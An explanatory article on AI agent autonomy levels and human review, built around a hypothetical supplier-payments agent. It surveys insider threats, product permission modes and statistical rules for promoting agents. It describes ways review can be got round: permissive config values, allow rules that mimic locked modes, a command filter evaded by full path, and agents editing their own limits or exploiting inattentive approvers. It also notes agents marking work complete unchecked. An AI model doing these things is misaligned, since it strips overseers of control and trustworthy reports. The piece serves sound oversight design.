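# Autonomy levels for AI agents and the insider who switches off review

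## What an autonomy level is and who can change it

An autonomy level is a setting on an AI agent that determines which actions the agent may take and when, if ever, a person must check them. The lowest level lets the agent only make suggestions while a person does the work, and the highest lets it act without prior review. Organisations raise the level because checking takes staff time, and an agent that needs approval for every step saves little time. But review also stops errors and fraud, and anyone who can change the setting can remove that review, sometimes with a single keypress.

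An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions as well as producing text. A chatbot can explain what is wrong with an invoice, but an agent with access to the accounting system can also correct it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and act within an environment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as usually combining a large language model with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning software.

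An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Someone can therefore raise an agent's autonomy level quickly, without making the agent more capable.

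One agent can also have several levels at once, with a level for each action class. An action class is a group of similar actions, such as editing documents or changing payments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Microsoft's *Run modes*, documentation for an agent that handles IT incidents and routine checks, recommends human review for production incidents and autonomous operation for daily health checks.

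The classes are hard to define because a class can include more than its author intended. Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A user can write a rule that lets the agent run any command beginning with "devbox run", a prefix that starts other programs inside a development environment. That rule also lets the agent run "devbox run" followed by a command that deletes the whole working folder.

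### Action review and promotion approval

Action review is a person's check of a single action before it takes effect. Promotion means raising the agent's level for some class of actions, and promotion approval is the decision to allow that. (Demotion is the reverse, a lowering of the level, which a person or an automatic rule can bring about.)

Reviewing an action and approving a promotion can both look like somebody clicking "approve", but they need different evidence. A reviewer has to judge whether one proposed action is right. Someone who approves a promotion has to judge whether the next several thousand actions will be right often enough without review, which no single action can show. A bad review lets through one bad action, while a bad promotion affects every later action in the class until somebody notices and reverses it.

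Some products let the user review an action and change the autonomy level in the same prompt. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, Anthropic's sample prompt offers the user four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. A plain yes or no is action review. "Don't ask again" is a promotion for one action class, and Claude Code saves it as a rule that applies to later sessions in the same code repository. "Switch to auto mode" is a much larger promotion, since in that mode a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. This design is sensible for a programmer working on their own machine, because the person who loosens the check also lives with the result. In a payments department, it would let the person assigned to review the agent's actions decide that they no longer need review.

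The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that system designers or operators must determine when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. This doesn't specify which person should make the decision, and most of the trouble with insiders comes from that gap.

### The payments agent

Suppose a company has an agent that corrects misspelt names, old addresses and wrong bank account numbers in the supplier records of its payments database. It makes 500 corrections a day, of which 2% are wrong. Action review catches 80% of the wrong ones, so on an average day reviewers stop eight bad corrections and miss two. The company treats all the corrections as one action class, although a wrong account number can do far more damage than a wrong postcode.

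The agent has four possible levels, a shorter scale than the five-level one that Feng and colleagues propose.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest-only | Proposes a correction | Makes the correction by hand |
| Act after approval | Proposes a correction and makes it once a person agrees | Checks each correction beforehand |
| Act and report | Makes the correction and lists it in a report | Reads the report afterwards |
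| Unattended | Makes the correction | Nothing, unless a problem comes to light |

The agent now runs at "act after approval". The next level up ends action review, although somebody still reads a report afterward. At that level, a wrong account number takes effect immediately, and the company may pay an invoice to that account before anyone opens the report.

Five people are involved. An operator runs the agent day to day and reviews its corrections. An agent owner is responsible for its results and can request a higher autonomy level for it. Two approvers decide whether to grant the request, and a log keeper keeps the record of who changed what. Formally, neither the operator nor the owner can raise the level, but whether that holds in practice depends on where the company keeps the setting.

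### Where the setting sits

An autonomy level is one or more stored values that software reads before the agent acts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls it a configurable parameter of the "harness", the software around the model that runs its tools and enforces its limits. Anyone who can write to where the value is stored can change the level, whatever their job title.

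The autonomy level is often set in an ordinary file. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex, its coding agent, lists a key called "approval_policy" in a file in the user's home folder. The key controls when Codex pauses for approval before it executes commands, and one of its possible values is "never". Claude Code has a similar file, but a user can also pick the mode with an option at launch or, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, by pressing Shift and Tab during a session. In business software, an administrator usually sets the level on a settings screen. According to Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver*, a "space admin" chooses whether the company's service-desk agent works autonomously or seeks approval from team members.

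A system-wide setting can override the review requirements on individual tools. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode that administrators can turn on for each tool, so that a sensitive tool waits for a person. But ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a system property that makes whole workflows run fully autonomously, including tools that would otherwise wait. The property is off by default, but a company that audited only its tools would miss it.

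Account permissions matter as much as the labelled setting. An agent acts through an account, which ServiceNow says can be, on its platform, that of whoever started the agent or a dedicated one for the AI. If the payments agent's account can write directly to the supplier table, only the software in between enforces the approval step, and a fault or an edit in that software could remove it. If the account can only add proposals to a queue, and a separate program applies the ones a person has approved, the agent cannot skip review even when its own settings would let it. But an administrator can undo this protection by giving the account a new role, without changing the autonomy setting.

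Organisations can also set the level through a central policy that overrides individual choices. Zhou and colleagues describe separate layers for user, project and organisation, with some organisation-level constraints that projects cannot override. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets administrators deploy "managed settings" that take precedence over users' own and can disable the more permissive modes. OpenAI offers similar administrator-enforced requirements for Codex. This is better than relying on a file in every employee's home folder, but the people who maintain the central policy can still raise the level, and they can do so for everyone at once.

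The weakest place to keep an autonomy level is the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. A company might write "always ask before changing a bank account number" there, but anyone who can edit the prompt can remove that rule, and the agent may break it even if it stays. Anthropic says that such instructions shape what its model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of their objectives.

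Two other parties can change the setting, and neither is an employee of the payments company. One is the vendor. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before most consequential actions. Anthropic then made auto mode the built-in default on some subscription plans and, from version 2.1.283, on all of them for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Anthropic keeps an existing user's explicit choice of another mode, and administrators can block auto mode. But an organisation that had never chosen a mode could find its autonomy level higher after a software update.

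An agent can also change its own autonomy level if its permission to edit files extends to the file that holds its limits. Claude Code has separate protections for such files, and an ordinary rule that allows edits does not switch them off. These protections don't apply in the mode that bypasses permission checks, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents never be allowed to change their own privileges.

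People other than the two approvers can therefore bring about a promotion of the payments agent. They include anyone who can edit the settings file or the prompt, grant roles to the agent's account, or change the software that applies approved corrections. Some of them may not know that they have this power.

### Three kinds of insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a reference page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. That includes nearly all staff, as well as contractors and vendors. For autonomy levels, it is more useful to define an insider narrowly, as someone with legitimate access who misuses it or makes a mistake with it.

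A malicious insider means to do harm or to profit. *Engineering Self-adaptive Authorisation Infrastructures* (Montrieux, de Lemos and Bailey, 2019) uses a standard division of such cases into sabotage, theft of intellectual property and fraud, and gives falsified money transfers as an example of fraud. In the payments company, an operator could raise the agent to unattended and then have it "correct" a supplier's account number to one that he controls. If the level is already too high, he may not need to raise it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both.

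A careless insider intends no harm. CISA divides such insiders into those who know the rules and ignore them (negligence) and those who make a mistake (accident). For example, an engineer might copy a settings file to the live system from the test system, where the agent runs unattended on made-up suppliers.

The remaining kind of insider acts under pressure from a manager or a deadline. CISA's page has no category for these cases. They deserve separate treatment because the cause lies outside the person, though they could also be classed as negligence, since the person knows the rule and breaks it. Suppose the quarter ends on Friday, 1,500 corrections are waiting, and the agent owner's manager wants the suppliers paid. The owner turns off review, intending to turn it back on on Monday. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview from the University of Nebraska Omaha, suggests better training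 or procedures to prevent honest mistakes and better worker engagement to prevent negligence. This owner already understands the rule and is, if anything, too engaged, so training or more engagement would do little.

The three cases look the same in the settings file: an account with the necessary rights changed one value. Conventional access control gives little help here because, as Montrieux and colleagues note, it assumes that a user who has logged in and holds the right permissions should get access. Official guidance on insiders does not yet seem to address agents either. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive, a different problem from an employee loosening the controls on the company's own agent.

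Organisations already have older tools for this. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives permissions to job roles, and roles to people, so an operator's login can lack the right to change the level. Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after two authorised people agree to it. An audit log records who did what and when, so that others can check it later. Each tool is relevant to a different question the payments company has to settle: who should be able to move this agent up a level, on what evidence, and how anyone would know.

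## The levels from suggest-only to unattended, and how products set them

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy long before AI agents existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included a ten-level scale for dividing a job between a person and a computer in their report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything, and over the next three levels the computer lists options, recommends one or selects one. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person time to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. From level 8 up, the person finds out what happened only by asking, or only if the computer decides to tell them.

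On this scale, the payments agent's suggest-only mode covers levels 2 to 4, "act after approval" is level 5, "act and report" is level 7, and unattended begins at level 8. The payments company has nothing at level 6, but it might want to hold every new account number for a day so that anyone who spots a mistake can cancel the change. That would take less staff time than approval, but a change that nobody looks at would still go through.

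The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself in all conditions). At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The big change comes at level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. Below level 5, a car's level applies only under stated conditions, such as on certain roads or in certain weather.

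Many people have borrowed the levels of driving automation to describe AI agents. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Separating Capability from Permission* that such analogies often merge what a system can do with what it is allowed to do.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by naming each level after the user's role. At every level, they imagine a user asking the same agent, with the same model and tools, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

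| Level and role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
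| 4. Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Supplies passwords and approves consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | Delivers a finished report | Reads the activity log or presses an emergency off switch |

These names can mislead. At level 4, where the user is called an "approver", the agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue or is about to do something consequential. The word also seems to fit the payments operator, who approves each correction, but Feng and colleagues assign level 1 to an agent that needs approval before it acts. A company that asked a vendor for an agent with "the user as approver" could get one that makes hundreds of corrections a day without asking.

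The user of a level 4 agent may specify in advance which actions count as consequential and so need approval. This lets the user decide how rarely the agent asks. Feng and colleagues list two further problems as unsolved. Users who have lost interest may approve requests without looking, and an agent whose goals conflict with theirs could exploit this to gain autonomy gradually.

They also propose that a third party outside the organisation, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". An autonomy certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent, with evidence that it behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would run its own tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. If the developer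 later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate could lapse until the developer renewed it. For example, the payments agent might need a new certificate if it gained the ability to email suppliers.

Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by first having it attempt a set of tasks alone. A user then helps a little more in each round until the agent passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its autonomy level. This seems to measure capability at least as much as autonomy, which they define as a design decision.

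A certificate would put a record of the permitted level where the company's staff cannot edit it. But it would not stop anyone from changing the live setting, because the agent's software reads the setting, not the certificate. Someone would have to build a check that compares the two.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil find that Feng's levels define the user's role clearly but include no procedure for rating what an agent can do or for weighing the consequences of a given level. Their own framework uses separate scales for capability and permission.

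| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Run one limited task when a person invokes it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
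| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Act within fixed goals and limits, with no approval of individual actions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

A C3 system can handle a request like "analyze this dataset". A C4 system can handle "build a market analysis report", which requires it to find the data, analyse it, write the text and revise it. Zheng and colleagues compare C3 to a junior operator, C4 to a senior one and C5 to a plant manager. Each permission level has a nickname: "hands on" for A1, "instructions on" for A2, "eyes on" for A3, "mind on" for A4 and "mind off" for A5.

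Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They next consider the possible damage, whether people could undo it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist, then choose a permission level with acceptable risk. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

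The reasoning follows ordinary office practice, where an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature. So a better model does not by itself justify a higher level. A new model might lift the payments agent from C3 to C4, which would raise the ceiling, but the company would still have to decide whether to raise the permission.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two systems in use. One repairs gaps in a platform that collects live data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a coordinating agent passes the work to specialised agents, which locate the gap, search the logs for its cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent rates only C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents break a goal into steps and carry them out. Assessing each agent separately would have set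 the ceiling too low.

ExxonMobil keeps this system at A3, one level below its ceiling. A supervisor monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Without oversight, a job that fills in data could corrupt other data that depends on its output, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. Zheng and colleagues still consider A3 safe enough because people can check the output against the true data, each agent reasons in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. They would also accept A2 for this system. Their point about reversibility seems a little optimistic, since people have to notice damage before they can reverse it.

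The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. It rates C3, but ExxonMobil holds it at A2, so it gives advice and people take every action. Its answers can't be checked against an outside record, and a correct reading often depends on an engineer's judgment. Mistakes can also be permanent, because a company cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues would consider A3 later for narrow, reversible tasks, if automatic checks on those tasks become good enough.

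Both decisions look sensible. The data system got more freedom because people can check its work and undo it. But Zheng and colleagues do not report error rates or incidents for either system, so the cases illustrate the method without testing it. They also say that technical controls, including tamper-proof logs, prevent an unauthorised rise to A4, but a log can only record such a rise.

### Where prior approval ends, and why the level belongs to an action class

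The level that matters to an insider who wants to avoid review is the first at which the agent acts without a person's approval. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and "act and report" on the payments company's. On Feng's scale, agents start doing some work without approval at level 2, though consequential actions can still require approval up to level 4.

On ExxonMobil's scale, an A3 agent may wait for approval, or it may act without approval if people can undo the action or some other safeguard limits the harm. Two agents can therefore both be recorded as A3 while a person checks every action of one and none of the other's. If somebody switched the payments agent from "act after approval" to "act and report", its A-level might not change. An organisation that uses this scale should also record, for each kind of action, whether a person approves it first.

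A single level for the whole agent hides similar differences. Suppose 25 of the payments agent's 500 daily corrections change a bank account number, and 2% of these are wrong, the same rate as for the other corrections. The agent then proposes a wrong account number about every two days. Reviewers catch 80% of them, so one gets through about every ten days. If the company promotes the whole agent to "act and report", a wrong account number takes effect about every two days, five times as often. If it promotes only name and address corrections, reviewers have 25 corrections a day to check instead of 500, a 95% reduction, and a wrong account number still gets through about every ten days or less often.

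The company can classify actions by how much damage a wrong one could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could still undo it by then. Looking up a supplier's record changes nothing, though an agent can expose any data it can read. Staff can correct a wrong address, but they can't take back an email that a supplier has read, and the bank may not recover a payment.

Deletion needs a stricter level than editing, even where backups exist. A backup makes a wrong deletion less harmful, but the backup can fail, and the agent would still have permission to delete. An action that belongs to two classes should follow the stricter rule. For example, if emails need approval and the agent wants to change an address and email the supplier about it, the whole action needs approval.

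The company can also change the action itself. If the accounting system held payments to a new account number for three days, staff would have time to correct a mistake before any money left. That delay would be a better reason to loosen review of account numbers than a more capable model would be.

### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents show most clearly how products turn these scales into settings. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code.

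| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second AI model has approved |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to checks by the second model |
| Don't ask | Only actions with approval in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks |

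The names of the modes are a poor guide to risk. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action it would otherwise have to ask about, although the name sounds permissive. According to Anthropic, "accept edits" mode covers not only edits but also commands that delete files within the working folder.

A mode sets one level for the whole session, and users can add rules for particular kinds of action. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. An "ask" rule makes Claude Code wait for a person's approval even in auto mode, so a team could let the agent work alone and still approve every upload to its shared repository. But a rule can miss the action it was meant to catch. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* gives the example of a rule against "curl", a program that transfers data over the internet, which doesn't catch the same program when it is called by its full file path.

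In auto mode, the second model blocks some actions by default, including releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud files and grants of new permissions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can clear many blocks by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, so the second model protects better against the agent's mistakes than against a user who means harm. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations.

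OpenAI's Codex controls autonomy through two settings, described in OpenAI's *Sandbox* in May 2026. A sandbox mode limits what the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond that limit. The sandbox can allow only reading, allow changes within the project folder, or impose no limits. The approval policy can make Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask.

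The approval policy and the sandbox setting have to be read together. "Never ask" is fairly harmless in a read-only sandbox, where Codex cannot make changes, but with no sandbox it gives the agent full access. An auditor who looked only at the approval policy could not tell these cases apart. Another setting determines whether approval requests go to the user or to a reviewing AI agent. That reviewer receives only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so actions inside it get no extra check.

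Amazon's coding agent Kiro has two modes. In autopilot mode, it works through a task without waiting for approval of each change, and in supervised mode it stops for the user to review its changes. Two modes are easier to understand than six, but they leave less room to treat a small edit differently from a deletion.

### Administrator locks

A programmer can usually change these settings alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI let an organisation restrict them. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the default starting mode for everyone's sessions, but users can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it with a separate setting. Another setting disables bypass mode. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* also distinguishes "managed defaults", which users can change during a session, from "requirements", which they cannot override.

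OpenAI sets both defaults and requirements for its own staff. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* turns on the reviewing agent by default and requires staff to use one of the two sandbox modes that limit what Codex can reach.

Even with the most permissive modes disabled, a user could write enough "allow" rules to get much the same effect. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a further lock that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. A company that wants to control the autonomy level needs that lock as well.

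The locks also have to reach each machine. Anthropic's servers deliver central settings to Claude Code when it starts and every hour after that. If delivery fails, Claude Code uses the last copy it received. On a machine that has never received one, Claude Code normally runs without the central settings, although any policy file on the machine still applies. The administrator can require Claude Code to shut down instead, but then nobody can start it while Anthropic's servers are unreachable. As of June 2026, Codex also continued without its central requirements if it had no valid saved copy and could not fetch a new one.

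In Claude Code, only Owners and Primary Owners can edit the central settings in the online console, but an Owner can still loosen the settings by accident. If a company keeps a strict policy file on every laptop and an Owner then saves an unrelated setting in the console, most of the strict policy stops applying. This happens because Claude Code, by default, takes most settings only from the highest-ranking source that contains any policy, and the console outranks the file. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command shows which source it skipped. An administrator can configure Claude Code to combine the sources instead.

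### How readily people give up review

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents, and The Greek Courier reposted it as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study used records of Claude Code sessions and of traffic from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models. Its figures on approval come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by the users' experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so anyone who worked without approvals had chosen to.

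New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI agent autonomy study Claude Code*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

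The most likely explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the agent as it works. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But interrupting is a weaker control, because it stops only what the agent has not yet done. The figures do not show whether the interruptions caught mistakes. They also do not prove that experience caused the change, since people who dislike working with agents may have left long before their 750th session.

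Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced the mode in March, still called approval of every file change and command a safe default. By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, but it gives no breakdown. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. These figures measure something different from February's, so they don't show how fast automatic approval has grown.

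A 97% approval rate could mean that people check carefully and 97% of the actions are safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

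These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers were not risking their own code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

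The study is bad news for anyone who relies on action review. The payments company's reviewers catch 80% of wrong corrections, about six times the testers' rate. That may be realistic for people whose whole job is to compare a correction with a supplier's letter, with no programming task to finish at the same time. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so people look harder at some things than at others. Still, the company should measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on it, for example by slipping known errors into the queue.

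Auto mode scored better, but who should be allowed to turn review off is a separate question. Before the default changed, the programmers in the February study moved their own agents to higher autonomy levels whenever they felt ready, without needing anyone else's approval. The payments operator would probably also feel ready after approving a few thousand corrections in a row.

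## What evidence should justify raising or lowering a level

A few thousand approvals in a row are some evidence that the payments agent can work alone. The strength of that evidence depends on which corrections the approvals covered and how carefully the operator checked them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use an agent's measured performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. It is harder to say how much evidence is enough and how much of it reflects the agent itself.

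### From a trial run to a promotion

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes three modes that lead up to independent work. In shadow mode, software records the agent's outputs but nobody uses them. In trial mode, the outputs can take effect, but a person reviews every one. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which outputs still need review.

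In a shadow run of the payments agent, staff would keep correcting supplier records by hand while the agent logged its own proposals separately. Someone would later compare the two. As long as the staff can't see the proposals, this comparison tests the agent without any help from a reviewer.

A shadow run can't show what happens once the agent starts changing things. It could show that the payments agent proposes the right postcode, but not that it avoids overwriting a change a colleague made a minute earlier. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, ranks tests by how close they come to real operation. Tests on stored data rank lowest, followed by replays of past incidents, sandboxes, shadow runs and small live trials of reversible actions. Zhao and colleagues argue that claims about a system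 should go no further than its most realistic test supports. Of the 22 systems they audited, only two had the power to change anything, and neither came with a controlled test of its results in live operation.

Once the agent makes reviewed corrections, the company can build up a separate record for each action class. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that hundreds of clean service restarts do not show that the same agent can safely replace passwords and keys. Likewise, 10,000 correct postcodes would not justify letting the payments agent change account numbers without review.

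A count of approvals is a poor record of an agent's performance. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting the date range. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would have got every query wrong on its own. The record should therefore include the reviewer's changes, the proposals the reviewer rejected or let time out, and the approved actions that somebody later reversed.

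The agent's own report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions in which one developer worked with a coding agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. Of the to-do items that the agent marked complete after an edit, 57.8% had no check between the edit and the marking. One developer's sessions can't establish a general rate, but the difference between marking work complete and checking it matters for payments too. A status of "correction applied" shows only that the database accepted the new value, and somebody still has to compare that value with the supplier's letter.

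The last step in promoting an agent is a person's decision. Shahid and colleagues offer a sample test for it, but leave each organisation to set the limits. The agent must have completed a minimum number of tasks with no critical incidents or policy violations, and reviewers must have rejected or altered its work no more often than a set limit. The rate at which it declines to decide must also fall within an expected range, since never declining is as worrying as always declining. If the agent meets these conditions, people in specified roles can approve the promotion.

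Two further checks are easy to forget. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that share work with AI, requires confirmation that the team has enough staff to do the checking the new level needs. "Act and report" achieves little if nobody has time to read the report. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) would also block a promotion until a test shows that the fallback version still runs. The payments company should try switching the agent back to "act after approval" before it depends on being able to do so.

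### A rule with four conditions

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, published in June, give a more exact rule. Both work for Pheo Inc, a company that makes a gate of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They divide an agent's work into skills and measure each skill's correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. They calculate it over successive windows, each with the same number of outputs. The agent can move up a level in a skill if:

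- the correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the latest rate is also at or below a fixed limit;
- enough outputs reach a passing score, where the organisation has a validated way to score quality;
- a person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded that decision.

Suppose each window is one day's 500 corrections. The payments agent gets ten of them wrong and the reviewers catch eight, so its correction rate is 1.6%. If the company's limit is 2%, the agent passes that condition.

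Even an agent that never changes would meet the requirement for a falling rate about 45% of the time, because luck would make its latest rate lower than the rate three days earlier. A flawless agent could never meet it, because a rate of zero corrections cannot fall. It would make more sense to require that the rate has not risen, which would still stop an agent that is getting worse.

Weber and Taneja don't say what the limit on the correction rate should be. Their pilot tested whether the system could measure the quality of an agent's answers and restore it after a change of topic, so it offers no evidence on whether the promotion rule works. Other proposed limits also have little evidence to support them. Jarmak mentions a practitioner who suggests promoting an agent when people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the figure. The payments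 agent is already above that figure, with 98.4% of its corrections approved, and it is still wrong ten times a day.

### How many clean runs are enough

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) derives the number of clean runs to require from the organisation's tolerance for failure. It starts from an agent that fails at a rate ε, with each run independent of the others. Each run has a 1 − ε chance of being clean, so the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N. If that chance is very small, N clean runs in a row are good evidence that the true failure rate is below ε.

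The organisation chooses how small the chance must be and calls it δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to δ and solving for N gives:

N = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

With a tolerance of 2%, the agent needs 149 clean runs, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) is 148.3, which rounds up to 149.

| Highest failure rate the organisation accepts | Clean runs needed | Example from Taneja and Weber |
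|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Editing documentation |
| 5% | 59 | Running ordinary commands |
| 2% | 149 | Changing a program's business logic |
| 0.5% | 598 | A stricter choice, with no class assigned |

A common rule of thumb is to stop checking after ten clean approvals. But ten clean runs can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time, because an agent with a 25.9% failure rate still has a 5% chance of that record. Taneja and Weber put the chance that the eleventh run fails at about 8.3%, if every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start. They acknowledge that Pheo's own product still defaults to ten.

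Even 149 clean runs leave considerable room for error. At a 2% failure rate, the payments agent would make ten wrong corrections every day. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a 0.5% rate, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. An organisation that can accept only a few failures per quarter should calculate its tolerated failure rate from that number. It should also allow for lucky passes when it runs many tests, because if it tests 100 action classes that are all right at the limit, about five will pass by chance.

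The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a supplier moves its head office and the agent makes the same address change in 149 related records, the company learns little more than it would from one. The agent makes 500 corrections a day, so the 149 runs could also come from a single uneventful morning. Bara uses time instead of a count, requiring five work cycles before an agent moves from full review to checks on a sample. With the two-week cycles in Bara's worked example, that takes ten weeks, long enough to include month ends and perhaps a quarter end. Bara's thresholds are estimates that nobody has yet tested in the field, but requiring both a minimum count and a minimum time would be better than requiring either alone.

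Another weakness is that Pheo's software resets the streak to zero after each rejection and lets the agent try again without limit. Even under a reviewer who catches every error, an agent that fails 5% of the time would eventually produce 149 clean runs in a row, after an average of about 41,700 reviews, or 83 days at 500 a day. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the average falls to about 22 days. The promised 95% confidence holds for a batch of 149 runs chosen in advance, not for the first clean streak. The company should therefore choose the batch beforehand and, if the agent fails, require a change to the agent before it tries again.

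### When the record is about the reviewer

The more serious problem is that the record counts corrections that a person approved, and promotion removes that person. Taneja and Weber write that when a reviewer has been stopping the agent's mistakes, a clean run "is evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". The company needs to know how often the agent will fail without its reviewer, but has measured only how often the two fail together.

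This is related to what statisticians call selective labels. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe it as a bias that occurs when past human decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a court can see whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge released them. At the payments company, the operator's approval turns a correction into a clean run, whether or not the correction was right.

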